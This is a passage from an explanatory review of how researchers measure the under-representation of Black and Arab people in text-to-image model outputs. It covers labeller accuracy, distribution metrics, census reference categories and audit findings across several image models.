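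The real validation had the same weakness. BLIP scored perfectly on SD XL's pictures of software engineers, but about 97% to 99% of those figures belonged to a single group, so a sample of 89 probably contained only one to three figures from all the other groups combined. On SD XL's pictures of "a person", BLIP's accuracy was 91%, but the largest group made up 84% to 88% of the figures by BLIP's own count, so giving that answer every time would have been only a few points less accurate.

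A better check would report recall for each group on a balanced test set, with perhaps 100 pictures of each of the four groups. A labeller that always answers "White" would then have an overall accuracy of 25% and a recall of 0 for Arab figures. Using 100 Arab pictures would also bring the margin of error for their recall down to about 10 percentage points. With only two, a labeller that recognises half of all Arab figures has a one in four chance of a perfect score.

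The check would also need to count false positives, which can easily make up much of the total for a rare group. Suppose that 2% of a model's figures are Arab, and that the labeller recognises 74% of them but also labels 1% of everyone else Arab. The measured Arab share would be about 2.5%, close to the true share, but two in five of the figures labelled Arab would not be Arab. In Balestri's audit, DeepFace labelled 23 of Gemini's 1,600 figures Middle Eastern. If it mislabels about 1.5% of White faces as Middle Eastern, all 23 could be mistakes.

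Errors of this size are too small to explain the finding about Black software engineers. If BLIP recognises Black faces about as well as FairFace does, it would turn a true share of 25% into roughly 20%, but at most 9% of Stable Diffusion 2's software engineers and 2% of Stable Diffusion XL's are likely to be Black or Arab. The finding about Arab engineers is less certain. If BLIP recognises few Arabs, it could make a modest share look close to zero, and nobody has published its recall for this group.

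### Comparing pictures without labelling people

Luccioni and colleagues proposed an alternative to individual labels in 2023. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2, and first generated 2,040 reference pictures from prompts that stated an identity, such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work". The prompts covered all 68 combinations of 17 ethnicity options and four gender options.

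BLIP's network then converted each picture into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to figures that look alike. A clustering program used these lists to sort the reference pictures into 24 regions. The regions have no ethnic labels, but the prompts used to generate each region's pictures give a good idea of the people in it.

Finally, Luccioni and colleagues generated pictures for 146 professions from prompts that didn't mention identity, and found the region each picture fell into. The most common region held 40% of these pictures. Its reference pictures came mostly from prompts for White men or for White people of unspecified gender.

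One study measured Black representation by adding up the regions in which "Black" was one of the four most common ethnicity phrases. It then divided the professions into fifths by the share of Black workers in official US labour statistics, and compared the total with that share.

| Professions | Black share of US workers | SD 1.4 | SD 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the fewest Black workers | 4.7% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
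| Middle fifth | 10.5% | 7.3% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Fifth with the most Black workers | 22.1% | 16.8% | 16.1% | 4.5% |

Both versions of Stable Diffusion produced more figures in these regions for jobs that employ more Black people, but they fell short of the Black share of the workforce in all but the first row. DALL-E 2 stayed at around 4% regardless of the job. The percentages only approximate the share of Black figures, because one of the regions also contains many pictures from prompts for Southeast Asian and Indigenous people. If anything, this probably makes the models look more diverse than they were.

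The method avoids forcing each engineer into a category, but researchers still need categories to write the identity prompts. Luccioni and colleagues started from the US census and added synonyms. Neither "Arab" nor "Middle Eastern" appears among the leading phrases for the ten main regions they describe, so the published results provide no information about Arab figures.

Adding "Arab" to the prompts might not be enough. If a model draws nearly every "Arab man" in a headdress, the reference pictures will form a cluster of men in headdresses, and a picture of an Arab engineer in a T-shirt will fall outside it. The comparison also relies on BLIP's network, so any difficulty BLIP has in distinguishing Arab faces from Indian ones could affect the results.

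### Is it acceptable to judge by appearance?

Luccioni and colleagues avoided labels partly because they believe that appearance cannot determine a person's race or gender. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that societies assign race by looks, class, presumed ancestry and state policy. Racial statistics therefore have no stable "ground truth". Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that the fixed categories in machine learning are centred on the United States and erase the experiences of mixed-race people.

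In an audit of image models, a labeller who identifies figures as Arab by their headscarves and robes is applying the stereotype under study.

The usual reply is that a generated engineer has no real identity to mislabel. What matters is how the audience sees the figure, and the audience also judges by appearance. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) make a related point in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, where they say that race is socially constructed but still has power, partly as "a way of mental sorting". They also warn against replacing racial categories with race-like groups found by clustering, because people will interpret those groups as races anyway. Some of this criticism applies to the 24 regions in the Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 study, although those regions come from images with explicit identity prompts.

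Kärkkäinen and Joo defend finer categories on grounds of fairness, calling the absence of major groups such as Middle Eastern people from face datasets "a strong form of discrimination". An audit without an Arab label avoids one kind of stereotyping, but it cannot show that Arabs are missing.

Judging ethnicity by appearance works well for Black figures, because viewers mostly agree. It works less well for Arab figures, because viewers often disagree about whether a figure is Arab or Indian, and a single label hides that disagreement. An audit could instead report the share of viewers who see each figure as Arab, and include viewers from Arab countries, who may notice different things. If three in ten viewers saw an engineer as Arab, that figure would add 0.3 to the count of Arab figures, whereas under a majority vote it would add nothing.

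## Measuring the gap against a reference distribution

Once every figure has a label, researchers can compare each group's share with a reference distribution. The result depends on both the measure and the reference, and several popular measures cannot show that Black or Arab figures are missing.

In the formulas below, $p_i$ is group $i$'s share of the pictures, $q_i$ is its share in the reference distribution, $K$ is the number of groups and $n$ is the number of pictures.

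### Measures for one group

The simplest approach is to take one group at a time and calculate the difference or the ratio between its two shares:

$$D_i = p_i - q_i \qquad\qquad R_i = \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If 2% of the pictures show Black figures and the reference share is 25%, the difference is −23 percentage points and the ratio is 0.08. This ratio means Black figures appear about one-twelfth as often as they would if the pictures matched the reference. A ratio of 0 means the group is absent from the pictures.

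Differences can make the absence of a small group look trivial. If a group has a reference share of 1% and the model never draws it, the difference is only one percentage point, but the ratio is 0. However, a single extra picture can double the ratio for a very small group. It is best to report both measures, along with the raw counts.

### Measures for the whole distribution

Many studies prefer one number per model, because it makes models easy to rank. The max-min score, which Fadahunsi and colleagues used for the software engineers, is the simplest:

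$$S = \max_i p_i - \min_i p_i$$

The total variation distance adds up the gaps for all the groups and halves the result:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |p_i - q_i|$$

The gap can be measured as the proportion of pictures that would have to show a different group for the output to match the reference. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, square each group's gap instead, which gives one large gap more weight than several small ones.

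Entropy measures how evenly the pictures are spread across the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With four groups, it runs from 0 bits, when every picture shows the same group, to 2 bits, when all the shares are equal.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the shares with any reference:

$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence $KL(p \,\|\, q)$ between the model's outputs $p$ and the reference $q$ is 0 when the two distributions match. If the reference is equal shares, it equals $\log_2 K - H$, so it gives no information beyond the entropy. The order of $p$ and $q$ matters because a group in the reference that the model never draws contributes 0 to this sum but makes the reverse, $KL(q \,\|\, p)$, infinite.

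The table shows these measures for four hypothetical models, with equal shares as the reference. Shares are listed in the order White, Asian, Black, Arab.

| Measure | A: 70/28/1/1 | B: 70/1/14.5/14.5 | C: 33.3/33.3/33.3/0 | D: 55/15/15/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min score | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Total variation distance | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Sum of squared gaps | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
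| Entropy (bits) | 1.01 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| $KL(p \,\|\, q)$ (bits) | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| $KL(q \,\|\, p)$ (bits) | 1.91 | 1.18 | infinite | 0.27 |
| Ratio for Black figures | 0.04 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| Ratio for Arab figures | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.60 |

Model B draws Black and Arab figures more than fourteen times as often as model A, yet the two have the same max-min score and nearly the same total variation distance. Model C scores better than model D on max-min, total variation distance and squared gaps, even though C draws no Arab figures and 15% of D's figures are Arab. D scores better on entropy and both versions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

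Even the measures that rank C and D more sensibly do not identify the missing group. When the reference is equal shares, swapping the names of the groups leaves every whole-distribution measure unchanged. A model whose figures are 70% Black, 28% Arab, 1% White and 1% Asian would get the same results as model A. The reversed divergence becomes infinite when a group is missing, but this doesn't show which group is missing or whether several are. Some analysts add a small constant to each share to keep the value finite, but the result then depends heavily on the constant.

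Whole-distribution measures are useful for tracking one model over time or comparing many models quickly, but a claim about Black or Arab figures has to be based on that group's individual share.

### What a max-min score guarantees

A max-min score does put a limit on the smallest group. Suppose that there are four groups, the score is $d$ and the smallest share is $m$. The largest share is then $m + d$, and the other two are at least $m$. Since all four add up to 1,

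$$4m + d \le 1, \quad\text{so}\quad m \le \frac{1-d}{4}$$

A score of 0.69 means that the smallest group has at most 7.75% of the pictures. This limit applies to whichever group is smallest, which in model B is the Asian group. The second-smallest group could have as much as 15.5%.

The max-min score also depends on which categories are counted. Fadahunsi and colleagues do not say whether they included their empty fifth category, "Other". If they did, the smallest share was always 0, and the score was the share of the largest group. A model that depicted the other four groups equally would then score 0.25 instead of 0. A score of 0.69 would mean that the largest group had exactly 69% of the pictures and that the smallest of the four could have had up to 10.3%. If "Other" was left out, the same score would allow the largest group up to about 77%. This does not change the overall result for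 Stable Diffusion, but comparing max-min scores from two studies makes little sense unless both treated empty categories in the same way.

### How much of a gap is chance

A max-min score cannot be negative, so chance can only raise the score of a perfectly even model. If such a model generates twenty pictures, with four groups equally likely in each, the average score is about 0.23. For larger batches of $n$ pictures, the average is close to $1.03/\sqrt{n}$.

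Fadahunsi and colleagues treat a score of 0.2 or less on a task as fair. This threshold is too strict for batches of twenty, because a perfectly even model would exceed it in 49% of them and so fail on about half of the 56 tasks. But the study contains 336 ethnicity scores, one for each task, model and prompt style. A perfectly even model would have scored 0.2 or less on around 170 of them, whereas the lowest was 0.30. Chance could explain a poor score on one task, but not why all 336 scores missed the threshold.

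Averaging the scores for many tasks does not remove the inflation, because each score is already inflated. Pooling the pictures before scoring them works much better. With 1,120 pictures, a perfectly even model would score only about 0.03. The inflation is smaller when one group clearly dominates a model's pictures, so it matters most when researchers try to show that a model has become fair.

A count of zero needs similar care. If a group's true share is $s$, the probability that $n$ pictures include nobody from the group is $(1-s)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest true share that is still reasonably compatible with a count of zero:

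$$s_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Number of pictures | Average max-min score of a perfectly even model | Highest true Arab share compatible with no Arab figures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.15 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.7% |
| 1,120 | 0.03 | 0.3% |

Twenty pictures with no Arab figures are enough to reject a true share of 25%, but not a share of 10%. A model with a 25% share would produce such a batch only 0.3% of the time. These limits assume that the labeller recognises Arab figures, which is doubtful.

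The chi-squared test checks whether a whole set of counts could plausibly have come from the reference distribution. It compares the observed count $O_i$ for each group with the expected count $E_i = nq_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

With four groups, a chi-squared value above 7.81 would occur less than 5% of the time if the model really followed the reference. Suppose twenty pictures show 14 White figures, 6 Asian figures and no others. If the reference is equal shares, each group's expected count is 5 and the test gives 26.4. A batch of 14 White, 3 Black and 3 Arab figures gives 22.8. Both results are strong evidence against equal shares, but the totals don't show which groups fell short. The individual terms help identify them, since Black and Arab figures contribute 5.0 each to the first total and only 0.8 each to the second.

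A chi-squared value grows with the number of pictures, so it does not measure the size of the gap. With 10,000 pictures, shares of 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% would differ significantly from equal shares, although the difference is too small to matter for most purposes. The test is also unreliable when an expected count is very small. A common rule of thumb is that every group should have an expected count of at least 5, which twenty pictures only just meet with four equal groups. For rarer groups, calculating the probabilities exactly is safer.

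### Four reference distributions

Auditors can compare a model's output with equal shares for each group, a national workforce, a national population or the world population. These references differ so much that whether a group counts as under-represented in the same images can depend on which one is used, especially for Arab figures.

The 2021 census of England and Wales is a convenient example because it recorded Arab identity and Fadahunsi and colleagues used its categories as a guide. According to the Office for National Statistics' *Ethnic group, England and Wales*, 81.7% of residents identified as White, about 9.3% as Asian and 4.0% as Black. Just under 0.6%, or 331,856 people, identified as Arab. The table shows how many of the 1,120 pictures per model and prompt style would depict each group if all groups had equal shares, and if their shares matched the census.

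| Group | Equal shares | Census of England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| White | 280 | 915 |
| Asian | 280 | 104 |
| Black | 280 | 45 |
| Arab | 280 | 6 |
| Mixed or other | – | 50 |

Equal shares would require about 45 times as many Arab figures as census shares would. (Using the rounded share of 0.6% gives seven Arab figures instead of six.) The categories don't match exactly. The study counted Middle Eastern figures in general as Arab, but Iranians and Turks in England would normally choose another census category, so the comparable census share should be somewhat higher.

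A model that matched the census of England and Wales exactly would have a max-min score of 0.81, or 0.85 if the mixed and other groups were left out. Stable Diffusion 2 scored 0.86 for software engineers. That score is far from equal shares, but it doesn't by itself show a clear departure from the population of England and Wales. Black and Arab people together make up 4.6% of that population. At most about 2% of the figures Stable Diffusion XL drew for software engineer prompts were in these two groups, so it fell short of even the census share. The upper limits for Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 are 9% and 21%, so their actual shares could be above or below 4.6%.

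A small reference share also makes a shortfall harder to detect. If a model drew Arabs exactly as often as they appear in the census, 89% of batches of twenty pictures would contain none. It would take about 540 pictures to have a 95% chance of at least one.

The next table compares a hypothetical model whose figures are 2% Black and 2% Arab with all four kinds of reference. The US workforce shares cover the fifth of professions with the fewest Black workers and come from the official statistics that Luccioni and colleagues used. The world shares are rough estimates based on the populations of sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries.

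| Reference | Black share | Arab share | Ratio for Black figures | Ratio for Arab figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of four groups | 25% | 25% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| US workforce, professions with the fewest Black workers | 4.7% | no data | 0.43 | unknown |
| Population of England and Wales | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.49 | 3.6 |
| World population | 15% or more | 5–6% | 0.13 or less | 0.3–0.4 |

Black figures are under-represented by all of these standards. The 2% share for Arab figures is far below an equal share, but more than three times the reference share for England and Wales.

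Using the world population as the reference would also change the ranking of models. More than half of the world's people live in Asia, so Stable Diffusion 3, which drew mostly Asian software engineers, would look much better by this standard than Stable Diffusion 2, which drew mostly White ones.

### A comparison with the US workforce

Naik and Nushi made an early comparison with a real workforce in 2023. They tested DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion, both long out of date, on prompts for occupations ranging from software developer to housekeeper, and kept the first 50 pictures of people for each occupation. Three crowd workers labelled every picture, and a label was used only if at least two of them agreed. Naik and Nushi then compared the shares of women and of White and Black figures with US labour statistics for 2022.

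DALL-E 2 generated no images of Black people for 31 of the 43 occupations (72%), and Stable Diffusion generated none for 16 (37%).

Some of these zeros could be due to chance, because 50 pictures is a modest sample. If the true Black share were 4.7%, as in the US professions with the fewest Black workers, about 9% of batches of 50 would contain no Black figures. At 10.5%, the share in the middle fifth of professions, only 0.4% would. Even if every occupation on the list had a Black share of only 4.7%, a model that mirrored the workforce would probably have produced about four zeros. Stable Diffusion produced four times as many, and DALL-E 2 nearly eight times as many.

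Stable Diffusion over-represented Black people among childcare workers by 48%, apparently meaning percentage points, and under-represented them among telemarketers by 21%. It heavily under-represented White people among housekeepers, construction workers and childcare workers. Averaging over all the occupations would hide these opposite errors.

Naik and Nushi also calculated the correlation between the models' shares and the labour statistics across occupations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly.

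| Share | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Black people | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| White people | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Both models followed the real pattern for women quite closely, although they often exaggerated it. They followed the pattern for race much less well. This weakens the common defence that image models simply reflect the world, at least for these two models and the US workforce. Even a high correlation would not have ruled out under-representation, because a model that showed Black people at exactly half their real share of each occupation would have a correlation of 1.

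Workers in a survey normally state their own race, but researchers can only judge a generated figure's race from its appearance. A group's share of the generated figures could therefore differ from its share in the survey even if a model copied photographs of the workforce perfectly.

### Why US statistics have no Arab share

Naik and Nushi labelled Middle Eastern figures but could not compare them with the labour statistics, which have no such category. US government surveys offer no "Middle Eastern or North African" option in their questions about race. Meguerditchian (2026) explains in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* that the Census Bureau classifies people who report a Lebanese, Egyptian or Iranian origin as White.

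According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the federal standard of 1977 recognised four races: White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and American Indian or Alaskan Native. It treated Hispanic origin separately, as an ethnicity. A 1997 revision split the Asian or Pacific Islander category in two but did not add a Middle Eastern category.

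US labour statistics count Arab engineers as White, so an auditor who uses them has no separate reference share for Arab engineers. An audit that labels Arab figures separately therefore uses a narrower definition of "White" than the statistics do. The auditor could combine the Arab and White figures to match the statistics, but the result would then stay the same even if a model replaced every Arab figure with a northern European one.

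Outside estimates give only a rough idea of the missing share. Meguerditchian reports 3.1 million people of Middle Eastern or North African origin if ancestry is the only criterion and 5.2 million if birthplace, language and other factors also count, or about 1% to 1.5% of the US population. The estimates include Iranians, who are mostly not Arabs, and cover the whole population, not software engineers or doctors specifically.

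These small shares also limit what older experiments can show. When Naik and Nushi used the prompt "person", neither model drew anybody who looked Middle Eastern in 50 pictures. If 1.5% of a model's pictures showed people who looked Middle Eastern, nearly half of all batches of 50 would still include none. The result is evidence against the models showing every group equally often, but it is not evidence that they show Middle Eastern people less often than their share of the US population.

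In March 2024 the US government decided to add the missing Middle Eastern or North African category, which the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) describes as "separate and distinct from the White category". Federal agencies originally had until March 2029 to start using it, but the Office of Management and Budget (2025) extended this deadline to 28 September 2029. In March 2026 it gave agencies another year to submit their plans for the change, but did not change the final deadline (Office of Management and Budget, 2026).

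The change may not go ahead. Alabama Public Radio (2025) reported that officials were considering not using the new categories at all. The Census Bureau had planned to include them in its large annual population survey, and JD Supra's *Census Bureau Plans to Implement New Race/Ethnicity Standards Over Time* gives September 2028 as the date for the first results. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports that the bureau has since stepped back from that plan.

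In September 2026, the government also proposed that the census stop asking about race (Wang, 2026, *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*). The proposed rule, set out in the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), applies to the count held every ten years, so it would not directly remove race from the labour statistics. But it would eliminate one of the main sources for a national reference distribution. The proposal drew nearly 150,000 public comments, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). Researchers still have no official US figure for Arabs in any profession.

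### Which reference is the right one?

The argument for using the workforce as the reference is that it separates the imbalance a model adds from the one that already exists. If 5% of the people in a profession are Black and a model's images of it show none, the model has made the imbalance worse, whether or not 5% is a fair share. People illustrating a news report about an industry may also want pictures that match its workforce.

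Naik and Nushi use labour statistics in this limited way. They warn that a model that matches the workforce is not necessarily fair, because the workforce itself is biased. A match shows only that the model doesn't propagate the bias further. They also point out that US statistics describe only the United States, although people use the models worldwide.

Fadahunsi and colleagues prefer equal shares, a standard called statistical parity, because they want image models to counteract existing imbalances. This argument depends on whether pictures influence what people think a profession looks like. If they do, a model that accurately reproduces a profession's imbalances could help preserve them.

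Even so, the argument supports drawing a larger share of Black and Arab engineers than the workforce contains, not equal shares specifically. Matching a national or world population could also achieve this. Equal shares also depend on how researchers divide people into groups, and no principle of equality determines which division is correct. Arabs would get 25% of the pictures in a scheme with four groups, but Middle Eastern people would get only 14% in FairFace's scheme with seven. The seven-group scheme also splits Asians into Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian people, which raises their combined share from 25% to 43%.

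Parity is still a sensible test for some purposes. It needs no labour data, so it can be used for Arabs in countries that do not count them, and it requires fairly few pictures. But it is easier to defend as a fixed standard for comparing models than as a description of what every set of pictures should look like.

Nizam and Davis's system asks the user for a target distribution, such as equal shares or the make-up of a particular country, and records it. A hospital in Cairo and a hospital in Oslo could reasonably want different pictures of doctors. Auditors can measure how far the pictures depart from the recorded target. Nizam and Davis do not claim to know the correct target, and argue that the important thing is to state it openly so that others can dispute it.

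Letting users set the target makes the disagreement over targets visible but does not resolve it. Most users will probably never set one, so somebody has to choose a default. In their experiments, Nizam and Davis defaulted to world statistics where available and to equal shares of six skin types otherwise. They acknowledge that users could also set biased targets.

A user cannot choose a share that the underlying statistics do not contain. Nizam and Davis's system uses a language model to look up the figures for a profession, and in their example the figures for "doctor" are 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% "Other". To match them, 58 of every 1,000 pictures would have to show a Black doctor. There is no separate figure for Arab doctors, so a model could show none and still meet the target.

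## Evidence from other professions and newer models

Audits of other professions mostly find that image models draw few Black people in skilled jobs, but the gap varies widely by model. Some models rarely draw Black people in any job, while others rarely draw them in prestigious jobs but often in low-paid ones. DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are partial exceptions. Few audits count Arab figures, and their results conflict.

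### Common in low-paid jobs, rare in prestigious ones

Early versions of Stable Diffusion generated noticeably different people for well-paid and badly paid jobs. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations. They used CLIP to compare each face with photographs of White, Black and Asian people, and labelled it with the closest group. By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were White, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States.

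Bianchi and colleagues also compared generated images of cooks and chefs. Most of the cooks were non-White, while most of the chefs were White. In the US workforce, White people make up a larger share of cooks than of chefs, so the model reversed the real pattern instead of exaggerating it. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and the researchers conclude that the images reflect ideas about prestige as well as existing imbalances.

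Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) describes a similar split. Bloomberg generated 300 pictures for each of 14 jobs, seven of them high-paid, and measured the skin tone of each face. Light-skinned figures dominated every high-paid job. Of the generated fast-food workers, 70% had darker skin, although 70% of real US fast-food workers are White. The pictures of chief executives and lawyers were close to reality, since more than 80% of the people in those jobs are White, so the racial distortions were largest in low-paid work.

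Skin tone alone cannot show how many of these workers looked Black. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) had people label the race of each figure that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated for high-income roles, such as doctor and engineer, and low-income roles, such as janitor and farmer. The Black share was 12% in the high-income roles and 17% in the low-income ones, while the Latino share rose from 3% to 32%. If the version of Stable Diffusion that Bloomberg tested behaved the same way, many of the darker-skinned workers it generated probably looked Latino.

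Kandinsky 3.0, a newer open model, produced a much sharper split for Black figures. *T2IBias* (Sufian, Distante and colleagues, 2025) tested it and four other popular open models, generating 100 pictures per model for each of ten professions. Nine annotators from several backgrounds, including Black and Middle Eastern ones, labelled all 5,000 pictures, and a label counted if a majority chose it. In most professions, 70% to 90% of Kandinsky's figures were White, but 75% of its caregivers were Black. Even if the model drew no Black people in the other nine professions, its average Black share would be 7.5%.

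### Rare in every job

Newer models generally show a less sharp split than Kandinsky. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) tested five models on 151 occupations in English and German. They generated 21,140 pictures, four for each prompt and model, and labelled the faces with FairFace. Across the five models, Black faces were uncommon in all six job categories, ranging from 4.8% in technical and engineering jobs to 7.8% in service and hospitality.

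Klassert and colleagues also compared the pictures with official German employment statistics, but only for gender, so their results cannot show whether the share of Black figures is low by German standards.

FLUX.1, from the German company Black Forest Labs, is one of the models that draw few Black people in any kind of job. Klassert and colleagues found a Black share of 4.0% for English prompts, and all 100 chief executives in Sufian and colleagues' audit were White. Porikli and Porikli counted no Black figures in either high-income or low-income roles. Their percentages for these roles are all even numbers, which suggests that each set contained only about 50 pictures. Even if 100 pictures include no Black figures, the true share could be as high as about 3%, so the results of these studies are closer than they look.

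Google's Imagen 4 Fast drew Black people even less often. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used prompts based on 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, such as "a person from Baltimore", and generated 100 pictures per prompt with each of three models. Only 172 of Imagen 4 Fast's roughly 15,000 pictures, or about 1%, were labeled "Black".

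The researchers deliberately included jobs, places and surnames with large Black shares in US census data, so a model that matched the census would have drawn many more Black people. Imagen 4 Fast drew a smaller share of Black people than the census recorded wherever the census share was above 5%.

Mucher and colleagues used another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the pictures. On 300 of them, its labels agreed with those of two human labellers (average kappa 0.72) nearly as well as the two people's labels agreed with each other (0.79). The clearest disagreements concerned Hispanic figures, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain such a low count of Black figures.

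For software developers, however, all three models came fairly close to the census figures, because few Black people work in that profession in the United States. This match is not evidence that the models represent Black people well, since a model that draws almost no Black people in any job would be fairly accurate for software developers but badly wrong for jobs with many Black workers.

A much smaller test suggests the same shortage in the full version of Imagen 4 and in xAI's Grok-2. Raza and colleagues generated ten pictures per job. In their published results for neutral prompts, neither model produced a Black chief executive, nurse or software engineer, and each produced one Black teacher. All of Imagen 4's chief executives and software engineers were White, and all of its nurses were Asian.

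Black people can also be missing when the default figure is not White. Sufian and colleagues tested ten professions, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image drew East Asian people in 95% to 99% of the pictures for nine of them. The exception was politicians, 98% of whom were White. Sufian and colleagues conclude that White men dominate high-status professions in all five models, but this is inconsistent with their own figures for Qwen-Image's chief executives.

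### Two partial exceptions

Of the five models in Klassert and colleagues' audit, DALL-E 3 had by far the highest share of Black faces. For English prompts, 16.2% of its faces were Black and 43% were White, and it was the only model with a White share below half. Its Black share was well below the 25% that would represent FairFace's four groups equally, but above the 10.5% in the middle fifth of US professions.

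The result is hard to reconcile with the hiring simulation by Bano and colleagues, who saw no Black people in one set of about twenty DALL-E 3 pictures. If the true share were 16%, only about 3% of sets that size would contain no Black people. The prompts probably explain the difference, because Bano and colleagues asked for portraits of particular candidates.

DALL-E 3 was also fairly consistent across languages. Its Black share was 13.4% in German, only slightly lower than in English. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's Black share fell from 8.3% in English to 0.5% in German, while its White share rose from 68% to 97%. The German set contained two extra kinds of prompt, but these varied only the grammatical gender of the job title and are unlikely to explain such a large change. DALL-E 3 may have avoided a similar shift by rewriting German prompts in English before generating the image.

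Visitors to the researchers' website voted on which of two models' pictures looked less biased. They ranked DALL-E 3 first overall, but in English they narrowly preferred Midjourney 6.1, even though 70% of its faces were White. Visitors saw at most four pictures from each model at a time, which is too few to judge its usual proportions.

The other partial exception is Stable Diffusion 3.5. Sufian and colleagues' annotators labelled 27% of its lawyers and 20% of its chief executives as Black. Both figures are above 14%, the share each of the study's seven groups would have if all were represented equally. Only about 5% of US lawyers are Black, according to figures that Mucher and colleagues cite, so the model over-represented Black lawyers relative to both an equal split and the US profession.

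Mucher and colleagues found the opposite in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a faster variant, which generally under-represented Black people and over-represented Asian people, including among chief executives. The two audits also differed in their labellers and prompt wording. Sufian and colleagues asked for "a photo of a lawyer", while Mucher and colleagues requested something like an ID photo, with a neutral expression and a clean background. It is unclear which of these differences matters most, but the encouraging result for lawyers does not apply to every version and use of the model.

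### Arab and Middle Eastern figures

Many of these audits cannot show how often a model draws Arabs. Bianchi and colleagues sorted faces into three groups and Klassert and colleagues into four, and neither used a Middle Eastern category. FairFace labelled 23% of DALL-E 3's faces Indian, but human viewers often confuse Indians and Arabs, so some of those faces may have looked Arab to them.

Two of the audits with human labellers suggest that Middle Eastern figures are rare. Porikli and Porikli report a Middle Eastern share of 3% in Stable Diffusion 1.5's high-income roles and 0% in its low-income ones, while FLUX.1 produced no Middle Eastern figures in either. Sufian and colleagues describe Middle Eastern figures as rare in SD XL's pictures, and elsewhere the shares they give for other groups often add up to close to 100%. Among Stable Diffusion 3.5's chief executives, for example, White,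 Black and Latino figures seem to account for nearly everyone.

Including a Middle Eastern viewpoint among the annotators makes these labels more credible, but the majority vote could still leave out some Arab figures. Sufian and colleagues marked a picture as uncertain and excluded it if no label won a majority. Viewers disagree more about Middle Eastern faces than about Black or White ones, so this rule probably excluded a larger proportion of the pictures showing Middle Eastern faces.

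Gupta and Brown (2026) reported a much higher Middle Eastern share in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. They generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. DeepFace labelled 8.9% of the figures Middle Eastern and 9.7% Black. If those labels are correct, the Middle Eastern share would be several times that of the US population.

However, the 8.9% is probably too high. Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace's gender labels on 50 pictures but report no check of its racial labels. DeepFace labelled about 61% of SD XL's figures White, whereas Sufian and colleagues' annotators found at least 76% in every profession. The gap may partly reflect different lists of professions, but DeepFace may also have put many White-looking figures into other groups. If 70% of the figures looked White and DeepFace labelled one in ten of them Middle Eastern, those mistakes alone would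 add 7 percentage points to the Middle Eastern share.

Image models can draw people whom viewers label Middle Eastern, but mostly for prompts that aren't about professions. When Porikli and Porikli asked for a terrorist, 98% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's figures looked Middle Eastern. The share for FLUX.1 was 67% in their table, although they write that both models exceeded 90%. For "a religious person", the shares were 30% and 20%, respectively.

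There is no good evidence that models draw Arabs mainly in low-paid jobs, as some do with Black people. Arab figures seem to be rare in both low-paid and better-paid jobs, and the prompt that most reliably produces them is unrelated to ordinary work.

### Commercial models and their developers' measurements

Balestri's audit of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 used prompts that named no profession, such as "a person" and "someone", so it shows whom these models draw without the associations of a job title. Small changes in wording had a large effect on gender. GPT drew men in 99% of the pictures for "a human being" but in only 28% for "someone". About 96% of the racial labels were White, and they hardly changed with the wording.

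DeepFace labelled 38 of GPT's 1,600 figures Black (2.4%) and none of Gemini's, but Balestri's skin-tone measurements suggest that Gemini drew dark-skinned people more often. About 33 of Gemini's figures had skin of type V or VI, the two darkest types on the Fitzpatrick scale. Only about four of GPT's figures had skin of type IV or darker, so most of the 38 labelled Black had fairly light skin.

The contradiction makes the exact counts unreliable, but Black figures are probably rare in both models' pictures, because very few of the faces had dark skin. The Arab share is harder to judge because about 13% of Gemini's figures had type IV skin, which is common among Arabs, Latin Americans and South Asians, yet DeepFace labelled nearly all of Gemini's figures White. Some of the figures with type IV skin may also be White women whose blush darkened the reading.

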